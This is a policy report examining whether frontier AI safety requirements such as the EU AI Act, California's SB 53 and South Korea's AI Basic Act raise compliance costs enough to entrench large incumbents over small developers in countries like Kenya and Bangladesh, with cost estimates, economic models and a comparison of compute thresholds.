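# Do Frontier AI Safety Requirements Entrench Incumbents in Low-Capacity Jurisdictions?

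## The claim and the economics behind it

Frontier AI safety requirements legally require developers of the most capable AI models to assess, test for, document or report serious risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the law's requirements as the first of their kind in the United States. The European Union's AI Act contains similar duties alongside many others. Complying with such laws takes engineers who can test a model, lawyers who can interpret the rules and people to write the documents.

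Critics object that much of the work of meeting safety requirements costs about the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million. A large American company can absorb the expense, but a small developer in Nairobi or Dhaka may not be able to. If it can't, it leaves the market or never enters, and customers buy from the large foreign company instead. If that company's gain lasts, the law has entrenched the incumbent. The concern is greatest in low-capacity jurisdictions, meaning countries whose regulators, laboratories, auditors and firms have few staff and little money for AI oversight or compliance.

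In this report, local developers are the firms and public bodies in the country that train models, adapt them or build products on them. Incumbents are the large, established AI companies, usually foreign. Regulators write and enforce the rules, but a weak regulator may not constrain both groups equally. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write in *AI regulation* that a company can respond to a new rule by complying, leaving the market, or evading the rule, which means moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving the same customers. Evasion costs digital services little, but it is expensive for a business whose assets are inside the country. A regulator with a handful of staff can therefore inspect a local start-up more easily than it can discipline a company that serves the same customers from California.

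### Three kinds of duty

The duties grouped under "AI safety regulation" fall on different firms, but much of the debate treats them as one burden. A Kenyan start-up that sells a credit-scoring product built on a foreign company's language model, for example, may have different duties from that company.

Whether a frontier duty applies depends on the scale of a model or the size of its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and count five to ten American firms that produce them. The start-up is not a developer of that size and has no frontier model to test. The duty could still affect it indirectly if its supplier raised prices or withdrew from Kenya.

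Documentation duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models apply to smaller developers than frontier safety requirements do. A GPAI model is one that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The EU requires its provider to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. A university laboratory that trained a modest Swahili language model and offered it in Europe could come under such rules even if its model posed no catastrophic risk. The credit-scoring start-up would mostly benefit, since it receives the supplier's documentation. If it retrains the model heavily enough, however, the law treats it as a provider too.

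High-risk duties apply because of what a system does, regardless of how capable its underlying model is. Credit scoring is a standard example, and a start-up that builds a credit-scoring system is directly subject to these duties. Under the EU's rules, it must manage risks, check its data, keep records, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour regulating large developers as companies, judge that rules on uses are often much more onerous than rules on models. They add that rules on uses also impose costs on model developers, because expensive compliance deters customers from adopting AI.

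So the cost of a conformity assessment for a lending product is not a reason to oppose a law on frontier models. A start-up whose product falls in a high-risk category is also not helped by a frontier law's exemption for small firms.

### The entry condition

The economic core of the claim is a short inequality. Let *m* be the margin, the share of each dollar of sales left after the costs that grow with sales, such as fees to a model supplier. Let *R* be the revenue a firm expects and *F* the fixed compliance cost, the part that does not grow with sales. Leaving other overheads aside, the firm enters if

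*m* × *R* ≥ *F*

and its break-even revenue is *F*/*m*.

Suppose *F* is $50,000 and the margin is 20%. The firm then needs $250,000 in sales to cover compliance. A firm with $300,000 in sales can cover it, but compliance takes 17% of its revenue and cuts what it has left from $60,000 to $10,000, so it has much less to invest. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the same $50,000 is 0.0005% of revenue.

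That contrast is the critics' strongest evidence, but it needs two qualifications. First, *F* and *R* must cover the same period. If the $50,000 is a one-time cost and the product sells for five years, break-even falls to about $50,000 in sales a year, before allowing for interest. Second, the comparison uses the large company's worldwide revenue, which is the right denominator only if one round of testing and paperwork serves every country. Where a country requires its own tests or forms, the incumbent will weigh that extra cost against its revenue there. A company with $10 billion in global sales but only $100,000 in a small country has no commercial reason to spend $50,000 on that country's separate procedure. It may withdraw, leaving the market to local firms or leaving customers without a supplier. Requirements that match those of a large market therefore favour the incumbent more than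 requirements unique to one small country do, at least where the regulator can enforce them.

Most firms also have other fixed costs, for staff, data, computing and premises. Call these *K*. Without the rule, a firm enters if *m* × *R* covers *K*; with it, *m* × *R* must cover *K* + *F*. The rule excludes only the firms in between:

*K* ≤ *m* × *R* < *K* + *F*

If *K* is $200,000 and the other figures stay the same, break-even sales rise from $1 million to $1.25 million. A firm that expected sales of $1.1 million stays out because of the rule. One that expected $600,000 would have stayed out anyway, for lack of customers or capital, so its absence isn't evidence of the rule's effect. If public relief, such as free testing or a waiver, took $40,000 off the bill, the rule would keep out only firms expecting between $1 million and $1.05 million.

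Entrenchment through compliance cost therefore requires five things, all of them together:

1. The duty applies to the local firm, either directly or through a contract that passes it down.
2. A regulator enforces the duty, or buyers insist on compliance before they sign. A rule that everyone ignores costs nothing.
3. The cost is large relative to the revenue the firm can earn in its market.
4. Exemptions, subsidies or shared facilities do not offset it.
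5. The firm would otherwise have entered or stayed, and its absence leaves the incumbent with a lasting gain.

The fifth is the hardest to show, because nobody can count firms that were never founded. It also fails if another local company gains the customers. The outcome of the first can change over time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) objects to a fixed definition of a frontier model because the frontier moves. A threshold that covers only the leading firms today will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

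### Raising rivals' costs

The entry condition works without any bad intent, but a second strand of the argument holds that incumbents support safety rules because the rules hurt competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the theory behind this strand, using a dominant firm that faces a fringe of small competitors. The firm could drive them out by selling below cost, but it would lose money now in the hope of later profits. Making their operations more expensive is safer because the firm's profits rise at once, even if the rivals stay in the market, and it needs no special reserves of cash. Salop and Scheffman list product standards and other regulations among the ways to do this, and they note that a mandatory standard can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

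If the dominant firm's output is held fixed, the strategy is profitable only when the market price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule adds *c* dollars to the fringe's cost of producing one more unit. The market price then rises by *c* × *s*/(*s* + *d*), where *s* is the number of extra units the fringe would supply, and *d* the number of units buyers would give up, for each dollar increase in price. If *s* is 30 and *d* is 10, a one-dollar cost increase raises the price by 75 cents. If buyers are more sensitive to price, so that *d* is 90, the price rises by only 25 cents and the strategy is much less attractive. Salop and Scheffman consider profit separately from whether rivals suffer and whether consumers do, because a strategy can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

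Safety testing fits this original version poorly, since a firm tests a model once rather than once per customer. In *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak (2015) supply a version that fits, based on fixed costs, which do not affect the price a firm sets from day to day but determine whether it stays in business. They show that a firm can profit from a rule that raises every firm's fixed costs equally, or even one that raises its own by more.

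As a hypothetical example, suppose each of *n* identical firms earns $144 million divided by (*n* + 1)² before fixed costs, as in the standard textbook model of firms competing on quantity. Two firms would earn $16 million each, three would earn $9 million and four would earn $5.76 million. If fixed costs are $6 million per firm, three firms can operate and keep $3 million each, but a fourth would lose money. If a rule then raises fixed costs to $9 million, the third firm would only break even, so it leaves. The remaining two each earn $16 million and keep $7 million after fixed costs. Each is $4 million better off despite spending $3 million more on compliance, while customers pay higher prices. This result requires that firms gain more from losing a competitor when there are fewer of them, which is true in most standard models of markets with few firms.

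By the same arithmetic, an incumbent gains only from removing a rival large enough to affect the price. A local developer with $300,000 in sales does not affect what a $10 billion company can charge, so the company would be foolish to put political effort into removing it. An incumbent that wanted to exclude rivals would target the next-largest laboratory, or developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A rule aimed at those rivals could also harm small firms in poorer countries, but they are unlikely to be the reason for it.

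### Regulatory capture

Critics most often use the word "capture". The economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in a 1971 article, whose best-known line is that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He argued that a few producers with much at stake can manage the money and coordination that lobbying takes, whereas millions of consumers who each lose a little cannot. ProMarket (2021) traces this step to the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. Stigler thought the favours industries seek from the state include control over the entry of new rivals.

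Scholars disagree about how far the thesis extends. An otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in the article, the first being that Stigler "overclaims" in his most famous line. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version that is more useful for AI. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can be good for health or safety on balance and still damage competition. Large drug companies handle the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to exit. Rules like these can hurt small firms even if nobody designed them to protect large ones.

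Capture can also work in the opposite direction from the one critics of AI law fear. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and gave the state growing reason to keep taxes and regulatory demands low. They add that regulators sometimes bend their laws to hinder imports and favour local industry. Hviid and Olczak similarly expect domestic firms to have a strong advantage in lobbying. In Kenya or Bangladesh, that advantage would belong to local developers. Because capture theory allows for strict, lax and protectionist rules, it cannot settle the question without evidence of what the companies asked for.

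### What the incumbents asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities. This is the closest proposal on the record to Stigler's control over entry, because an agency can delay or refuse a licence, so a newcomer could meet every cost and still be kept out. In the same month, however, OpenAI wrote that projects below a significant capability threshold should not need licences or audits. Congress did not adopt the licensing proposal. By June 2026 OpenAI was promoting a federal blueprint that, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, among other things.

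The companies have not acted as a bloc either. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required safety plans for frontier models and exposed developers to damages for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. If they had expected the bill to drive out rivals while burdening them little, they would have had reason to welcome it.

Anthropic did support the later and lighter SB 53, on the grounds that frontier developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risk and that the law exempts smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. That endorsement was part of the background in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture investor then advising the White House on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He said it was largely responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

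Salop and Scheffman's theory requires a rule that costs the incumbent little and injures its rivals, and only the first condition is met here. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, acknowledged that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had safety frameworks like the one it would make law. A rule that obliges a company to do what it already does costs that company very little. But the proposed thresholds exclude small rivals. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives the 2025 cutoffs as about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. A year later Anthropic (2026) published a fuller framework with a higher revenue floor. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations, a common legal measure of scale)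 and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. At $500 million in revenue, even a $5 million compliance bill, a hundred times the figure in the earlier example, comes to 1%. Terms like these could burden a mid-sized laboratory, but they would not apply to a start-up with $300,000 in sales.

Most recently, Sacks attacked the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that its 10²⁵ compute threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This objection, which repeats Ball's point about moving frontiers, is serious if compute is the only test. It loses most of its force if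 a company must also meet a revenue or spending test, as in the June framework, which would exclude small companies however cheap computing became. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated that framework's ideas into legislative language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

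Safety advocates, by contrast, attacked the same bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The draft would also override state frontier laws, including SB 53. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The threshold, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury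 to more than 50 people. Anthropic said after the backlash that it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

These provisions mostly lower *F* in the entry condition. Cheap audits and a single national rulebook save money for every firm the law covers, and a high bar for blocking a model protects any developer with models to release. Hashim sees a company putting its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. If he is right, this would fit Stigler's account of an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. But it would not be entrenchment, because a rule that is too lenient on the company that shaped it does not by itself keep other firms out.

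A firm's support for a rule is evidence that the firm expects to benefit, but it doesn't establish capture. Besides the exit of rivals, the firm may expect one federal law in place of many state ones, a better reputation, protection from a competitor's accident, or less danger. Support is a good reason to read the scope clause with suspicion, but neither support nor opposition can replace reading it. A law that every incumbent fought could still ruin small firms if it applied to them in full.

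All of this lobbying took place in Washington and Sacramento, and it affects Nairobi or Dhaka mainly if lawmakers there copy the American proposals. Anthropic's framework advises other governments to tailor its recommendations to their "capacity and authority". The revenue and spending tests exempt small developers. A legislature that copied the testing and reporting duties without those tests would impose all of *F* on firms that the American proposals exempt.

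## What testing and documentation cost

The fixed compliance cost *F* in the entry condition covers several jobs. A lawyer has to work out which duties apply to a product. Engineers write technical documentation and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do and how it fails. Testers carry out red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully. Some laws require a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how a firm builds, checks and corrects its products. An outside body may audit the work, and someone has to keep all of it up to date.

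A firm pays for a quality management system once, however many products it sells, but it documents and tests each product separately. A company with twenty products can spread the cost of the system over all of them, while a start-up with one product bears the full cost.

Many of the published estimates go back to one document, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission. Its figures for a high-risk system, sorted by what makes a firm pay again, are these:

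| Part of the bill | A firm pays for each | European estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal classification | use, and each country's law | no figure |
| Record-keeping and information for users | system | €8,017 a year |
| Accuracy, robustness and security tests | system, and again after major changes | €10,733 a year, including €5,000 for outside security testers |
| Outside examination | system | €18,200 |
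| Quality management system | firm | €193,000–330,050, including one product's file and review |
| Upkeep of that system | firm | €71,400 a year |

### The 2021 study of high-risk systems

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of five requirements from a Commission white paper, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. For each requirement, they listed the activities a firm would have to perform, such as checking data or holding meetings, and took the minutes per activity from tables the German government uses to estimate the cost of paperwork. The total was 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Adding €5,000 for security testing, €500 for extra data and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time gives €29,277 a year for one system. Robustness testing and human oversight account for almost two thirds of that sum, and record-keeping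 for only 15%.

The 17% figure that critics of the law later used comes from dividing €29,277 by €170,000, the reference cost for developing a system.

This method assumes that compliance costs rise in proportion to the value of the system. The assumption let the team scale its figures up to the whole economy, but it makes the 17% a poor guide to small firms because it rules out the effect the critics fear. Under this assumption, a system that cost €17,000 to build would cost €2,928 a year to keep compliant. If every system instead needed the same hours of compliance work, that figure would be €29,277, or 172% of the development cost. The true figure presumably lies between the two, since a simple system needs less testing but someone still has to read the rules.

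Certification is an additional cost, which Renda and colleagues estimate at €23,000 for a system that goes through an outside examination. The certifier charges €18,200 for about 50 hours of work, and the firm's own staff spend another 150 hours, worth €4,800, preparing the file. The total falls to €16,800 if the product must pass another examination anyway.

The quality management system costs far more. The team relied on interviews with one specialist, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a medical-device company with 100 employees and a single product. Building a system from scratch would cost the company a one-off €193,000 to €330,050. Upkeep would add €9,000 a year for an audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee. Upgrading an existing system would cost €117,750 to €174,800. (The study's table swaps these two column headings.) Six of the eleven people who answered a survey at the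 team's workshop considered Cobbaert's figures the most realistic.

For smaller companies, the team treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and scaled the other half with staff numbers, while the costs of the annual audit and the full-time employee stayed the same at any size. A firm of 50 would then pay €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year, including upkeep. The same formula gives €177,000 to €252,000 for a firm of ten. That is about two thirds of what Cobbaert's company would pay with ten times the staff, and one of the ten employees would work only on compliance. The Commission's own consultants therefore conceded part of the critics' case, writing that the upfront cost "could effectively impose an entry barrier to the market" for SMEs, although they expected only a moderate effect on SMEs' survival if the law covered only high-risk systems.

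Some omissions make these numbers too low. The figures leave out external legal advice and the sales a firm loses while it waits for a certificate. Experts at the workshop also thought that AI specialists earn more than €32 an hour, and that testing would cost more than the team assumed because no common procedures existed. But many firms already test their products and keep records. Allowing for that and for learning over time, the team cut its estimate for 2025 to €18,629 per system, or 11% of development cost. The Act as adopted also lets providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including credit-scoring systems, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They avoid the certifier's €18,200 fee but still need a quality management system.

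### How 17% became €31 billion

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the proposed law would cost €31 billion over five years. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson describe as a "high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* His press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that costs would reach €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

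CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all European AI investment. The law's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total and the Commission expected to be between 5% and 15%. CEPS also objected that only a company that meets none of the requirements already would incur the full 17%.

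The study's own projections support this reconstruction. If the law covered every AI system and no firm had already done any of the work, the projected costs to Europe for 2021 to 2025 would total €31.3 billion under the higher forecast of market growth. With 10% of systems covered and existing practice taken into account, the total is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification. Mueller's headline figure was therefore about seven times the study's central case, including certification.

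Most of that gap comes from the share of AI systems counted as high-risk. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes Mueller as saying that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". His report had classed sectors making up about 35% of the economy, by value, as high-risk. CEPS replied that the law regulates particular uses within a sector, such as software that decides school admissions, not the whole sector. Even if 35% of all AI systems were high-risk, the study's figures would imply about €8.5 billion in compliance costs before certification, well short of €31 billion.

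Mueller's other figure, a bill of up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized firm, is better supported. CEPS called it too high and suggested that he had added €330,000 for a new quality management system to €71,400 for its upkeep. He may have, but Renda and colleagues also added setup and upkeep, and they give a first-year cost of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company of 100 with no existing system. Mueller, however, presented the top of that range as what a typical firm would face. He said it would consume about 40% of the profits of a business with €10 million in turnover. In later years the same business would pay €71,400 for the system, or about 7% of those profits.

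Commission officials also disputed the figure. One told Tech Monitor that the Center's costs were "largely overstated". According to ITIF, Commission staff thought it misleading to count quality management, because most companies making AI systems already had it in place. A medical-device maker may have it, but a three-year-old software start-up is much less likely to. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the Commission had underestimated the costs and asked why it had ignored SMEs that would be deterred from investing in AI at all.

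The total cost for Europe, in the billions, matters little to whether the requirements entrench incumbents. The total can be small while the cost to one young firm is ruinous, and the reverse is possible too. The cost that affects entry is that of a first quality management system, which the 17% figure does not include.

### One firm, four estimates

In *The AI Act: help or hindrance for SMEs?*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues at the Italian consulting firm Intellera modelled an AI provider with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and about €3.4 million in research and development spending. They estimated that the Act would cost it between €229,444 and €3.98 million a year, depending on the method.

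The highest figure comes from treating all of the company's revenue as spending on AI development and adding €29,277 in compliance costs for every €170,000. The company would then spend 17.3% of its revenue on compliance and need 71 full-time compliance staff, nearly half its workforce. Basing the calculation on research spending instead, on the grounds that sales and customer service create little compliance work, reduces the cost to €610,947.

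Their preferred method adds up individual costs instead of using the proportional formula: €146,400 in yearly software and quality-management fees, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for certification. The total is €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue. In the final version, publicly funded innovation hubs do some of the work, which lowers the total to €229,444.

The third estimate is the most plausible of the four, but it has weaknesses. The €138,000 is 4% of research spending, the midpoint of a 2% to 6% range that the consultants drew from their own evidence. They also count €71,400 as a software fee for quality management, though in the 2021 study that sum was mostly one employee's salary. They leave out the one-off costs of setting up the infrastructure, the costs most likely to deter a new firm. The 1.3% therefore applies to an established company with €23 million in sales and is of little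 use for judging the burden on a start-up that has no sales yet.

### General-purpose models

For developers of large general-purpose models, the shares are much smaller. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published the analysis while negotiators were settling the Act's final text. The estimate covers Article 28b, the European Parliament's version of the rules and the strictest then under negotiation.

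The estimate has three parts. Internal evaluation costs €362,500 for a model at 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming five extra staff work full time for three months on San Francisco salaries. External evaluation costs €101,162, assuming outside experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days and one model in ten fails and has to repeat the process. Documentation and quality management add a flat €360,000.

Testing and documentation cost about €824,000 on an investment of €61 million at 10²⁴ FLOP, and about €1.41 million on an investment of €2 billion at 10²⁶ FLOP. The cost rises by 70% while the investment grows 33-fold, so the share of investment it takes up is about 19 times as large for the smallest models in the range as for the largest. This is the pattern the critics describe, but the cost would trouble few companies able to spend €61 million.

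The share depends heavily on the €61 million figure, for which The Future Society counted the purchase price of the chips and assumed that every developer employs a team costing €41 million a year, whatever the size of its model. A university group or lean start-up would spend far less on staff. With a €2 million team and the same hardware, the share at 10²⁴ FLOP would be 3.7%, and higher still if the group rented its chips for a few weeks. The estimate also does not cover models below 10²⁴ FLOP, so it does not establish that the same duties would be negligible for the much smaller models that most local developers train or adapt.

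The Future Society was also arguing for stricter binding rules for models at 10²⁴ FLOP, which it recommended "with great confidence that this would not hinder innovation". But some of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and the strictest text, work against its case by raising the estimated cost. The adopted Act is lighter for most developers because it requires evaluations only for models with systemic risk, a category presumed to start at 10²⁵ FLOP.

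Most of the flat €360,000 comes from the 2021 study's €330,000 for a quality management system. Both this estimate and Intellera's therefore rest partly on what one expert in medical software told Renda's team, so their agreement on quality-management costs is not independent confirmation.

### What testers have spent

In 2022, a Stanford team led by Percy Liang released HELM, a broad set of tests for language models, and ran it on 30 models. The team reported paying commercial providers $38,001 and using about 19,500 GPU-hours for the models it ran itself.

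Testing agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, costs more per attempt because the model reads and writes far more text. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts at just under $2 each. Labour was a large hidden cost, since setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week before they built shared software to do it. They also paid for runs of one agent whose results they had to discard because of leaked data.

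The model under test affects the price more than anything else. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents working on Earth systems and natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), running forty construction finance tasks five times each cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on open-weight models. The same volume of text would have cost about $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8. Long simulations cost more. In *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents by replaying world events, a single run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus, not counting the cost of grading answers and hosting a search model.

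This pattern favours local developers, because most of them adapt small or open-weight models and would pay prices at the low end. Those who build on a frontier model through its provider's interface benefit less, because they pay list price for every test.

Repeated testing can still be expensive. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a single run of one software-engineering benchmark cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model, and a development team may need dozens of runs. Falling model prices have not reliably reduced the bill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, stayed roughly constant, while for some models it rose into the thousands of dollars. Models became cheaper per word, but developers also made them larger and had them reason at greater length. A firm's bill will fall if each year it tests only the previous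 year's level of capability, but it may not fall if the law requires testing the newest systems with the newest methods.

These benchmarks all measure ability, but a regulator may want evidence of harm, and collecting it requires people. The 2021 study priced outside red-teamers at €200 an hour. A human-uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help, needs recruits, supervisors and sometimes a laboratory. Neither Renda and colleagues nor The Future Society included such a trial in their estimates. It makes sense for a frontier model but not for a credit-scoring product.

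Language adds to the cost of testing, mainly for developers outside rich countries. An American developer testing in English can download BBQ, a standard test of social bias, for free, but its questions are built around stereotypes common in the United States. To make an Indian version, BharatBBQ, researchers had to identify stereotypes that matter in India, including those about caste and region, rewrite the questions around them, and then translate and check the results. They turned 49,108 examples in one language into 392,864 in eight. A developer in Nairobi who wanted an equivalent test in Swahili or Luo would have to go through the same steps.

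Physical products face further compliance costs. PerceptIn, a start-up that makes low-speed autonomous vehicles, had to satisfy different authorities in each place where it operated. In *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023), Weiyue Wu and Shaoshan Liu drew on the company's experience to warn of a "compliance trap" for start-ups that had budgeted for research but not for regulation. This evidence comes from one company, and road vehicles need safety approval whether or not they contain AI. It supports the claim about high-risk applications better than the claim about frontier models.

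### The bill in Nairobi

European estimates overstate what a Kenyan firm would pay for its own staff but understate how much of a burden the total would be. Suppose an engineer in Nairobi costs an employer €20,000 a year, compared with €62,400 in the European study, and a start-up with ten staff has just raised €500,000 in seed funding. Suppose also that auditors, certifiers and outside testers charge their European rates because few local firms offer the service. The start-up would face these costs if it sold in Europe or if Kenya copied the European requirements.

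| Bill | Original estimate | At the assumed Nairobi wage | Share of the seed round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high-risk system: five requirements and outside examination | €52,277 | €32,900 | 7% |
| New quality management system, first year | €177,000–252,000 | €88,000–126,000 | 18–25% |
| Documentation for one GPAI model | €20,000–30,000 | €6,400–9,600 | 1–2% |
| All the GPAI duties in Article 28b | €824,000 | €198,000 | 40% |

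The problem is clearest in the first row. The Nairobi wage in this example is 68% lower than the European wage, but the bill is only 37% lower because outside fees stay the same. The bill equals ten months of one engineer's pay for a European firm and almost twenty months for the Nairobi firm.

The credit-scoring start-up from the earlier example could assess its own system, so it would not need a certifier or outside audits. It would still have to meet the five requirements and run a quality management system, which would cost about €55,000 to €73,000 in the first year, or 11% to 15% of its seed funding. At the 20% margin used earlier, it would need €275,000 to €365,000 in sales to cover that cost. For a firm that raised €1 million, the same cost would be about 5.5% to 7.3% of its funding.

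The two GPAI rows differ so much because the duties require different amounts of work. Documenting a model takes one person at the start-up a few months. The full Article 28b package would cost two fifths of the start-up's money, even with the quality management system scaled down to ten staff. No firm with €500,000 trains a model at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the Article 28b row shows what would happen if a legislature imposed evaluation and quality-management duties with no size threshold. The row's total also depends on the firm being able to hire red-teamers at Nairobi wages. The Future Society's estimate includes two specialists at about €425,000 a year each. Three months of their time would cost €212,000, more than everything else in the row.

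### Machine-written paperwork

Small firms can use language models to draft much of the documentation, but the savings are limited. In the 2021 study, record-keeping, information for users and the certification file together cost about €12,800, a quarter of the €52,277 total for one high-risk system. If AI halved these documentation costs, a European firm would save 12% of the total.

The Nairobi firm would save only 6%, because the time it saves is cheaper. Outside fees make up 72% of its bill, compared with 45% in Europe, and a start-up can't reduce those by writing faster. Someone also has to check the drafts, since the company remains responsible for any false statement in them. AI may help more with testing, by generating test questions or grading answers. *FutureSim* used an inexpensive model to grade more than 10,000 answers for under $50. This makes evaluations cheaper to run, but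 if the law requires an independent evaluator, the firm gains only if the evaluator passes the saving on.

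## Which developers frontier safety laws reach

Compliance costs hurt a local developer only if the law applies to it. Lawmakers have mostly decided which developers have frontier duties based on how much computation they used to train their models and, in the United States, on their revenue.

### The thresholds

The European Union has two training-compute thresholds. The lower one comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, which treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. This threshold is only indicative, so a model above it that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. The upper threshold is in the AI Act itself, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping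 General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The provider of such a model must red-team it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents, although it can try to rebut the presumption.

California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Every developer above it must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will use the same two thresholds when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill New York's legislature originally passed used a threshold of $100 million in computing spending instead of revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to switch to revenue when she signed the bill in December 2025.

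South Korea's AI Framework Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 requires developers to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. According to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), the decree applies these duties only to systems that are trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

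| Law | Compute line | Other tests | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GPAI models | 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Model is general and generates text, speech, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Commission can also designate a model | Evaluation, red-teaming, security, incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue for the full duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports |
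| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports |
| South Korea, Article 32 | 10²⁶ FLOP | State of the art, and a serious, widespread risk | Risk management, accident response, reports to the ministry |

Park found no Korean model at 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2026. Probably only a few American models had passed that level, including GPT-4.5, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶. The safety requirements in Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act therefore do not apply to Korean start-ups. These start-ups have complained that the Act burdens them unduly, but they must be objecting to its other parts, such as the duty to label AI-generated content.

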